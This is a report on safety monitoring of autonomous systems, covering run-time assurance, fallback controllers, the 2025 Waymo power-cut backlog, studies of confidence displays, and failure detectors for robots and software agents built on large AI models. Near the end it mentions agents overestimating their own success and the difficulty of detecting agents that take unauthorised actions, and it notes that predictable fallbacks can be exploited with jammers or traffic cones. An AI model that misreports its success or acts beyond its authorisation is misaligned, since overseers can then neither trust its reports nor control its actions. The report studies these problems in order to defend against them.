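When an indicator falls, the best response can be completed before harm occurs and does little damage if the alarm is false. If only one in six of a monitor's alarms is true, an alarm may be a good enough reason to slow a robot down, but it would be a poor reason to land an aircraft in a field.

| Response | Time it takes | Harm from a false alarm | What it depends on |
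|---|---|---|---|
| Inform someone | None, if nobody has to act yet | Small, until people stop reading the warnings | A recipient who can use the information |
| Slow down | Seconds | Small | Lower speed being safer |
| Narrow the task | Minutes to weeks | Moderate, as some work stops | Knowing which part of the task the problem affects |
| Ask a person | Seconds to minutes | Small for one system, large if many ask at once | A working link, free staff and a safe place to wait |
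| Hand over control | Five seconds or more | Moderate, and a hurried takeover can itself cause an accident | An alert operator with working controls |
| Switch to a fallback | Under a second to start, longer to finish | From a brief stop to a lost aircraft | A fallback that works without the failed part |

Slowing down is often a good first response to a doubtful warning because it shortens the stopping distance and gives more time to check the warning. Halving a car's speed doubles the time before it reaches an obstacle and cuts its braking distance to about a quarter. A fixed-wing aircraft can slow down only so far, because it needs speed to stay in the air.

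Narrowing the task makes sense when a problem affects only part of it. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo paused all its freeway driving in the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's regulator had already barred the cars from its freeways because some had driven through construction zones. The regulator's reaction to these incidents prompted the change, but an indicator that tracked errors near roadworks might have justified the same restriction earlier. A few false alarms could have been acceptable because the cars could still use other roads.

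Asking a person for advice requires different things of them than handing them control. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes how an unsure Waymo car contacts a remote team member, who suggests the safest action without taking control. Nobody has to steer at short notice, but the car needs somewhere safe to wait for the answer.

### How much time is there?

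Suppose a taxiing aircraft is 3 metres from the edge of its permitted strip and drifting towards it at 0.5 metres per second. It will reach the edge in 6 seconds, and the monitor needs 2 seconds to detect the drift.

If a person then needs 5 seconds to take over, the response takes 7 seconds, by which time the aircraft is half a metre over the edge. If automatic brakes can stop the aircraft in 3 seconds, the response takes 5 seconds and the aircraft stops at least half a metre inside. (The real margin would probably be larger, because the drift slows as the aircraft does.)

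Engineers could make the human takeover work by cutting the detection time to less than 1 second, but that usually requires a more sensitive threshold, which causes more false alarms. They could also keep the aircraft further from the edge, since it drifts 3.5 metres in 7 seconds.

Automatic braking can also come too late. If the aircraft drifts at 1 metre per second, it covers 2 metres before the monitor detects anything. Even if steady braking halves the distance it drifts over the next 3 seconds, the aircraft moves another 1.5 metres and ends up half a metre over the edge. A warning at a fixed distance is therefore not enough, because the latest point at which braking can still work depends on speed.

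### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance builds this timing into the control system. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

1. A complex controller does the normal work. It may be a neural network or experimental software that nobody can prove safe.
2. A monitor repeatedly measures the system's state, such as its position and speed.
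3. A switching rule determines whether the complex controller may keep control until the next check.
4. A fallback controller takes over if it may not. Engineers keep the fallback simple enough to verify.

Engineers can then base the safety argument on the last three parts and improve the complex controller without proving each new version safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this architecture for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. It is a research agenda, so it does not show how well the architecture works with such models.

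The rule for switching to the fallback is the hardest part to get right. A popular rule is to predict what the complex controller will do over the next few moments and switch if the prediction includes an unsafe state. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this rule does not guarantee safety, because inertia and delays can make an accident unavoidable before the fallback takes control.

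For example, suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose also that the monitor predicts the robot's position half a second ahead. When the robot is 9 metres from the wall, the monitor predicts that it will be 4 metres away, so the complex controller keeps control even though braking can no longer prevent a collision. The rule switches to the brakes with 5 metres left, and the robot hits the wall at about 7 metres per second.

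The system has to switch to the fallback while it is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. At its full speed of 10 metres per second, the robot is in that set if it is at least 10 metres from the wall. At 5 metres per second, 2.5 metres is enough. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another metre between checks at full speed, so it has to switch with at least 11 metres left.

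Miller and colleagues point out that this rule can also be needlessly cautious. If the complex controller was about to steer around the wall, braking at 11 metres interrupts a safe manoeuvre. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with numerical rewards, to find a better switching rule. Their reward scheme favours use of the complex controller, but the penalty for entering an unsafe state outweighs any reward gained by doing so. In most of their simulations, which included aircraft following a leader and avoiding obstacles, the learned rule allowed significantly more use of the complex controller. The safety proof applies to the best possible rule for a modelled system, so engineers would still have to check that training had found a safe rule and that the real aircraft behaved like the model.

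The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use run-time assurance to limit the behaviour of aircraft with complex functions. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021.

A human pilot takes the place of the complex controller in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing on its F-16 fighters in 2014 after years of test flights. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a terrain map. When the escape path is about to come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had blacked out in a hard turn. The system acts very late because earlier action would interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. It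 can wait this long because it checks whether the escape will still work, and not just whether the present path leads to the ground.

Run-time assurance still needs a correct measurement of the system's state. If a taxiing aircraft gets its position from a failing neural network, it may seem to be on the centreline while it leaves the runway. A rule based on that position would then never trigger the switch to a backup controller.

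### An experiment with a fallback that needs no camera

Sinha and colleagues designed their controller for this problem. Their monitor checks whether the network's estimates are still reliable, and the fallback does not use those estimates. For the taxiing aircraft, the fallback was to brake to a stop using only a speed measurement, which stayed accurate when the camera was useless.

At each step, the controller calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan has to end in a state that is safe without the network, such as standing still on the runway, even if the current position estimate is wrong by up to the tolerated error. Both plans must begin with the same command, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the aircraft has already started a fallback that can still succeed.

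The researchers tested the controller in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. The aircraft taxied at about 5 metres per second and had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Every run began in clear conditions, and each had a one-in-three chance of a disturbance. These were the possible disturbances:

- darkness
- motion blur
- random image noise
- rain
- rain with motion blur
- snow on the tarmac
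- falling snow with snow on the tarmac

A disturbance began 13 to 19 seconds into the run and built up over 5 seconds. Its final strength ranged from barely noticeable to almost complete loss of visibility.

With the tolerated risk set at 10%, the aircraft did not leave the runway in any of the 900 test runs. The monitor probably stopped the aircraft in at most about a third of the runs, since the other two-thirds had no disturbance and false alarms were rare. When the stopped runs were simulated without the stop, over 80% of them failed.

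The remaining stops, fewer than one in five, were unnecessary for safety even when the monitor had correctly detected a large error. An aircraft can remain safe with a position error of more than 1.3 metres if it is near the middle of the runway or the error soon passes. An unnecessary stop could still cause problems, because the method does not allow a return to normal operation after the fallback starts, and an aircraft standing on a busy runway is a hazard.

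Engineers need to plan the fallback before a fault occurs. In one simulated test, a drone used a camera to land, and its fallback was to climb away. When the camera failed, the fallback-safe controller aborted the landing, but the drone crashed under a controller that assumed its position estimates were always reliable.

In another test, a drone had to cross a road without coming down on it. The fallback-safe controller slowed the drone before the road so that it could still land on the near side until the controller found a way to reach the far side. A controller that looked for a landing place only after the camera failed came down on the road. The drones had a perfect monitor, so these tests are evidence for planning ahead but not for the monitor's accuracy. They also show that keeping a good fallback available can limit normal operation even when nothing goes wrong.

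### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests arrived in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

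Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes Waymo cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, and reports that service resumed a day later. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, about 70 people are on duty at any time to help the whole fleet, or roughly one for every 36 cars.

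Seventy people can be more than enough to answer requests from 2,500 cars on an ordinary day. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute. (The timings and request rates in this example are illustrative.) If each car asks once an hour, about 42 requests arrive every minute, and most get an immediate answer. If a power cut raises the rate to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait more than four minutes.

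Sending a request was sensible for any single car, since answering it took someone a few seconds and might prevent a collision. But the cars were sending requests for the same reason, so each request also delayed the answers to others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the support system treats every car as a separate case.

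The delays also affected emergency services. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

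Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is less clear-cut, because the cars' software determined when they requested help. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the backlog, so engineers would have had to simulate many cars sending requests at once.

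One remedy is to have cars request human confirmation less often. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals don't need to request confirmation. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that the cars can manage without that check, though people had confirmed some of them.

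Another remedy is to have more people available. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also wanted extra permit requirements for large fleets. But more staff can't help a car that has lost its connection. CBS News reports that mobile service failed during the power cut and cars lost contact with their base. A car therefore also needs a fallback it can complete alone, such as leaving the intersection and parking. It should start this fallback before the queue or a lost connection leaves it standing in traffic.

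### When no stop is safe

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no single response is safe for every machine. Parking is a good fallback for a taxi because a parked car is usually harmless, but stopping at once can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something. A two-legged robot, for example, may fall on someone if its motors switch off.

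An aircraft can't simply stop in flight, so engineers need to rank several fallbacks, such as circling, flying home, landing at a prepared site, and coming down away from people. Suppose a drone has 12 minutes of battery left and needs 8 to fly home. It can circle for at most 4 minutes while it waits for an operator's answer, and then it has to turn back or lose the option of flying home. If the fault also affects navigation, flying home may never have been possible.

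A fallback can also expose a military unit to the enemy. Suppose a driverless truck's navigation indicator falls while its convoy is under fire. If driving on carries a 10% chance of losing the truck in a ditch and stopping carries a 40% chance of losing it to enemy fire, the truck should keep going. An hour later, with nobody shooting, the risk of stopping may be only 1%, and the same reading should make the truck stop. Its sensors may not distinguish the two situations, so a commander has to set the rule before the mission and be able to change it.

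An opponent can also exploit a predictable fallback. If trucks always stop when they lose satellite navigation, an enemy with a jammer can halt a convoy where it has set an ambush. In 2023, activists in San Francisco exploited a similar weakness in robotaxis, immobilising them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

An air-defence battery that ceases fire protects friendly aircraft but may let a real missile through. When confidence in the classifications falls, commanders could instead narrow the battery's task, for instance by allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles and requiring a person to approve every other shot. This restriction might have saved the Tornado in 2003 if the person had had enough information to refuse. It would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had classified it as a ballistic missile.

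## Do people rely on a system more appropriately when it shows its confidence?

People sometimes rely on a system more appropriately when it shows its confidence. In most experiments, they rely on it more when the displayed confidence is high and less when it is low. This improves their decisions only if the displayed confidence separates good advice from bad better than they could by themselves. If the displayed confidence is wrong, it can make their decisions worse.

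### What counts as success

A display succeeds if people accept good advice more often and reject bad advice more often. Higher reported trust is not enough, because raising trust in an unreliable system would do harm. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) use "hit rate" for the share of good advice that people accept and "correct rejection rate" for the share of bad advice that they reject.

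Suppose a planning aid recommends one of two routes for a drone and is right 80 times in 100. Engineers add a confidence display, and the operator's decisions change (the figures are illustrative):

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Bad advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 1.15 | 1.12 |

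Joint performance, the accuracy of the person and the machine together, has gone up by two correct decisions, but the operator now accepts 16 bad routes instead of 10. If a bad route can destroy the drone and a needless rejection wastes a few minutes, the display has done harm.

Sensitivity measures how well the operator tells good advice from bad:

sensitivity = *z*(share of good advice accepted) − *z*(share of bad advice accepted)

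Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. In the example, the operator became more willing to agree with the aid, a tendency researchers call bias. Sensitivity hardly changed, meaning the operator got no better at judging the aid.

Reliance shows in behaviour, such as how often people switch to a system's answer after first choosing another, or how much of the driving they leave to a robot. Trust questionnaires record people's opinion of the system as a whole, usually after a batch of tasks. The two measures can easily disagree. For example, a display that makes an operator take over at the right moments may leave the overall rating unchanged, because it raises trust in some cases and lowers it in others. Reliance also depends on more than trust in the machine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*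 (2026) reports that people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% when they were most confident. That analysis covered only 27 people.

### Pilots, robot operators and drivers

The best-known evidence in favour of showing confidence comes from aviation. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but they call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot who trusts a wrong diagnosis can therefore make the stall worse. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other fifteen saw its confidence change as they flew.

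The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. But according to Tatasciore and colleagues, a common strategy was to go against the aid whenever its confidence was low, even though some of that advice was right. If there are two options and low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, someone who always rejects it will be right only 40% of the time.

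*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether a robot's forecast of its own success helps the person supervising it. The 155 participants, recruited online, had to get a simulated robot across a grid. They could drive it themselves, let it drive or abort the task. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself, and hitting a crater ended the task. On some tasks, a line above the map showed how confident the robot was of reaching the goal, such as "good confidence". The stated confidence came from the robot's simulations of the task for some participants and was picked at random by the software for others.

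The pay scheme gave people a reason to rely on the robot when it was likely to succeed. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted it and 0.1 for each manual move. On a route that takes 30 moves, someone who drives the whole way safely keeps 2 points, so letting the robot drive earns more on average whenever its chance of success is above 40%.

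Teams failed less often with the simulation-based reports than with no reports, but the effect was modest. The paper gives a Cramér's V of 0.22 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), but its test statistic and sample size imply about 0.15. The test also treats every task as independent, although each person did about eight. People aborted more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been tasks they gave up on, which could still have been the right decision.

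To measure reliance, the researchers subtracted the number of moves the participant made from the number the robot made, then divided by the total. If the robot made 30 moves and the participant 10, this "control proportion" is 0.5. It was significantly lower when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". Participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so an inaccurate self-assessment could lead people to rely on a system too much or too little.

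Trust ratings rose slightly with the simulation-based reports, but not significantly. The quality of the robot's driving affected them far more, by one standard deviation or more. The researchers suspect that participants rated how well the robot drove rather than how well it assessed itself. However, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports increased trust, better performance and better choices of when to let the robot drive.

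In automated driving, the display has to prepare a driver who may be doing something else. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues put 34 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself for 20 minutes on a motorway with patches of fog, while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. One group also had a stylised beating heart on the instrument panel. Its rate rose linearly with the fog, from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red whenever the rate increased. The car issued only one takeover request, 7 seconds before a collision.

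Drivers shown the heartbeat adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed, understood the situation better before taking over, and took over more safely. They also had a significantly higher workload and did worse on the search task. In an earlier study that Kunze and colleagues describe, a display of seven bars let drivers spend longer on other tasks and still take over faster, so the extra workload may come from the heartbeat format. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of errors in the indicator itself. The displayed heart rate followed the visibility exactly, so no driver saw a calm heart in thick fog.

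### Why accurate confidence may add nothing

Tatasciore and colleagues used a task closer to military work and found no clear effect of showing the system's confidence. They asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with 25 seconds for each decision. A software aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant the aid was right 90% and 60% of the time, which was accurate.

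| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence shown, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| "Highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% |
| "Somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% |

The students plainly used the labels. When the aid was highly confident, they agreed with it more, decided faster and reported less workload. But they accepted more bad advice as well as more good advice, and overall they made the right choice about 85% of the time with the labels and 84% without them. On the "highly confident" missions they were right about 88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every recommendation.

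One likely reason the pilots benefited and the students didn't is that the students could check the advice. Everything they needed was on the screen, and they had chosen the right vehicle 83% of the time in training with no aid. A pilot usually can't see the tail from the cockpit. If so, displayed confidence helps most when it gives operators information they can't get any other way. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so a new experiment would have to test this guess.

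Other results are just as mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who were shown an AI's confidence relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In an experiment cited in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, showing confidence as a percentage had limited effect on people who also knew the AI's measured accuracy. Although there are many papers on trust, a 2026 literature review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found only three studies of how AI systems express confidence.

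Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, mostly address related questions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) starts from a meta-analysis that found that, on average, people working with an AI do not outperform the better of the two working alone. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies showed no effect. Many designers worry that users will trust a system less if it shows uncertainty. This evidence concerns information sources in general, not machines, but it gives designers little reason to hide uncertainty.

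### When the displayed confidence is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people which of three cities each of a series of photographs showed. After giving a first answer, participants saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 participants, but its average displayed confidence differed between the groups.

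| Average confidence shown | Adoption rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction therefore removed about 40% of the benefit. People rejected good advice from the underconfident AI and accepted bad advice from the overconfident one. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem. Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that the percentages were wrong.

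In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants during training that the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. But participants also trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its good advice. Their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Correcting the displayed confidence before anyone sees it is probably better. Engineers who know that an average reading of 80% goes with 70% success can often fix that in software, whereas a user has to adjust for it every time.

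*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Its 184 participants solved 20 hard logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice that was right half the time and was labelled high, medium or low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels matched whether the advice was right, but by only 2 points when the labels were misleading. Low-confidence labels did harm mostly by leading people to reject correct advice. The odds ratio for rejecting rather than accepting correct advice was 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 with misleading ones.

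The 20 points are probably close to the most a confidence display could achieve. In the "matching" cases, high confidence always went with a right answer and low confidence with a wrong one. Even a well-calibrated system is less reliable than that, because one in ten recommendations it makes with 90% confidence should be wrong. The misleading cases are also more extreme than ordinary calibration errors, since the confidence label was misleading every time.

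A confidence display can also change how people judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved closer to the AI's and stayed there after the AI was no longer involved. For most participants, this made their self-confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. An operator who takes over from an overconfident machine may therefore be somewhat overconfident too.

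### Ignored warnings, lost vigilance and too many machines

Repeated false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, which is known as alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. Hospitals have this problem on a large scale. In a study published in 2014, the nursing researcher Barbara Drew and her colleagues found that monitors at 77 intensive-care beds sounded an average of 187 alarms per bed per day. About 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they reviewed were false.

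In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Suppose an operator does this with the monitor that catches 95% of unfit periods but whose alarms are true only 16% of the time. If the operator can't tell which alarms are true, they will act on about 15% of real problems, compared with 95% if they acted on every alarm.

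False alarms can also have nearly the opposite effect. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that people searching images for mines were worse at telling mines from other objects, and less confident in themselves, when they used an automatic detector that raised many false alarms than when they worked alone. The researchers suggest that participants may have stopped checking and gone along with the detector. Telling them how many false alarms to expect did not significantly help.

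People can also miss a failure because the system has run reliably for a long time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more of them after the first half hour. Automation makes this worse by giving people good reason to look elsewhere. Kunze and colleagues cite evidence that complacency is particularly strong with highly automated systems that fail only once. They add that even an operator who trusts a system exactly as much as it deserves, and divides attention sensibly, will sometimes be looking away when it fails. A confidence display does little to help if the operator has to remember to look at it, so Kunze and colleagues had the screen flash red.

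An operator who supervises several systems can't check them all at once. If one person supervises 12 drones and takes 10 seconds to read each one's indicators, they check each drone once every two minutes. If a falling indicator gives 30 seconds' warning, the operator has a 25% chance of seeing it in time, and less if responding takes a while. Software could list the least confident drones first, but the operator would then rarely look at a drone that reported high confidence but was wrong. The robot studies by Conlon and colleagues avoided this problem by having each person supervise a single robot.

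### Numbers, words, colours and reasons

Numbers are the most precise way to show confidence, but that precision is useful only if people interpret the numbers well. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which an aid helped people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. The aid showed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used the aid. The same number can also be interpreted differently. Fregosi and colleagues point out that one study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium.

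Words are quicker to read but need a fixed meaning. In their 2022 grid experiment, Conlon and colleagues used "good" for scores from 0.25 to 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. In their 2024 trials with a real robot, "good" covered 0.6 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. With both scales converted to 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 was "good" in the first study and "very good" in the second. An operator who moved between two such robots would have no way of knowing that the word's meaning had changed. Training can fix the meaning, as it did for the students who learned that "somewhat confident" meant 60%.

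Colours attract attention from the corner of the eye, but a three-colour light can show only three levels. A drop from 89% to 88% may turn the light from green to amber, and a further drop to 61% may leave it amber. About one man in twelve also has some difficulty telling red from green. There is little direct evidence about how colour affects reliance. The heartbeat display combined a colour, a number and an animation, and the experiment did not test them separately. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", led to better responses than alarms with only "ok" and "too high".

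It also matters whether a display describes a condition (a status display) or prescribes an action (a command display). In an icing study by Sarter et al., accurate advice helped pilots, but inaccurate advice made them do worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Status displays, which showed where the ice was, gave more robust benefits. A status display leaves the pilot a chance to notice that the symptoms don't fit, but acting on it takes longer.

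Showing people the reasons for a system's advice has had both the best and the worst results. When Tatasciore and colleagues showed students how the aid had scored each vehicle, acceptance of good advice rose from 86% to 91%, sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and decisions became about a second faster. Rejection of bad advice hardly changed (72% and 73%). *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which also found that more transparent automation improved accuracy (a large effect) and speed (a medium effect). However, it made people more dependent on the automation.

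These reasons were useful because they exposed the aid's errors. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the chart had no symbol for rain. Reasons that only sound plausible are much less helpful. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read explanations from a language model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence and stated reliance were the same whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation, but they were more confident when the AI displayed high certainty.

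In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) found that a moderate amount of information about uncertainty supported appropriate reliance best. When an operator has only seconds to act, a sensible display might be a short status message with one reason the operator can check, such as "position uncertain: camera and satellite differ by 4 metres". No experiment has compared this format with the others.

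### How far do these results apply to trained crews and commanders?

Studies of professionals have also found that displayed confidence changes reliance. Besides the study of instructor pilots, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that when a breast-cancer aid displayed low confidence, users trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis. The size of the effect may differ between professionals and other users, because professionals often start from a different level of reliance.

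*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* shows how much reliance can vary between groups of users. Dermatologists who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. In a similar experiment, members of the public classifying paintings switched to the AI's correct answers more often and kept their own correct answers less often. For users like these dermatologists, a display mainly needs to help them accept good advice. But experts can also rely too much on a system. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when their aid was right and 40% when it was wrong, and the Patriot crews of 2003 relied too much on their computer's classifications.

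Simulators leave out danger, fatigue and months of routine, and the experiments also have far too many failures. The students' aid was wrong on a quarter of missions and the puzzle solvers' on half. Such frequent errors keep people alert and give them practice at rejecting advice, but a crew whose system fails once a year gets neither benefit. Kunze and colleagues allowed only one failure per driver for this reason, and still regard that rate as unrealistically high. Longer studies are rare and may not measure reliance. Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch driving videos with displays of uncertainty over three days, but because nobody was driving, they recorded perceptions such as trust and how safe people felt.

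No published experiment appears to have tested how commanders respond to confidence reports. Results from operators are a weak guide, because commanders have more time, see less detail and make different decisions. A military exercise could test this by giving some headquarters confidence reports on their autonomous units and giving others none. The organisers would make a few of the reports wrong, then count how often each headquarters committed units that were unfit for the mission and how often it held back units that were fit.

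## Do these indicators work for robots and software agents built on large AI models?

These indicators work in part, and better for some failures than others. Detectors for robots can often tell a failing run from a successful one in simulation, but they do much worse on real robots doing new tasks. Software agents can predict which tasks they will fail somewhat better than chance, but they overestimate how often they will succeed, by 55 percentage points in one experiment. There is much less evidence that any indicator can detect an agent taking unauthorised actions.

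### What changes

General-purpose robots and software agents often have no stated operational design domain to check against, because nobody can list all the objects, websites and requests they will meet. Engineers know a taxiing system's task in advance, but a general-purpose robot may be told to "clear the table" in a kitchen its designers never saw, and a software agent may be told to "sort out my travel expenses".

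Unfamiliarity is also a weaker warning sign, because these systems are meant to handle new tasks. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) note in *SAFE* that robot models that succeed on 80–90% of familiar tasks typically succeed on 30–60% of new ones. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would therefore raise false alarms on up to 60% of them.

Failure can also mean completing the task in a way the user would have forbidden. A robot asked to clear a table could throw away the papers on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a task-completion rate would count this as a success, and that refusing every request does not solve the problem either. Zheng and colleagues add that a model's strong benchmark results do not show that the whole system will stay within its operational constraints. They propose that each component have written assumptions, for example about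 sensor quality or response time, and report "unknown" when one of those assumptions fails. This would restore part of the missing design domain, but only the part covered by the written assumptions.

### How a detector can tell that a robot is failing

Many recent robots learn tasks by imitating recordings of people doing them. A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both kinds of system usually plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again.

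One source of evidence is the network's internal features, the numbers it computes when choosing a movement. Engineers can measure how far these are from the features recorded during training, or train a small second network to recognise features that tend to go with failure.

The other source is the consistency of successive plans. Suppose a robot plans ten steps, carries out five and plans again. If the old plan put its hand 30 cm from the edge of the table at the eighth step and the new one puts it at 31 cm, the difference is normal. A jump to 45 cm, followed by a jump back, suggests that the robot no longer has a stable plan. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) divides the mismatch by the range of the planned movement, so 2 cm counts ten times as much in a 4 cm movement as in a 40 cm one. It also averages the mismatch over time, because a robot may have a good reason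 to change its plan once.

Plan consistency and internal features catch different failures. Seligmann and colleagues tested both signals on six real tasks with two robot models, with about 80 runs for each combination. Plan consistency did well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. Internal features did better when the robot kept retrying the same action or fell back on a habitual movement that did not suit the scene. Raising an alarm when either signal crossed its threshold was the only method that did well on nearly all the tasks, and it added 3 milliseconds or less to each planning step.

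### FAIL-Detect: learning only from successes

Collecting examples of failure is slow and can damage the robot. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore built a detector, FAIL-Detect, from successful runs alone. It has two parts:

1. A score measures how unlike the successful demonstrations the current situation is. In the version that did best overall, a network learns to convert ordinary observations into random noise with a known bell-curve shape. An unfamiliar observation tends to end up far from the centre of the curve, which gives it a high score.
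2. A threshold, set by conformal calibration on other successful runs, changes during the task, because a score that is normal while the robot reaches for an object may be abnormal once it should be holding it.

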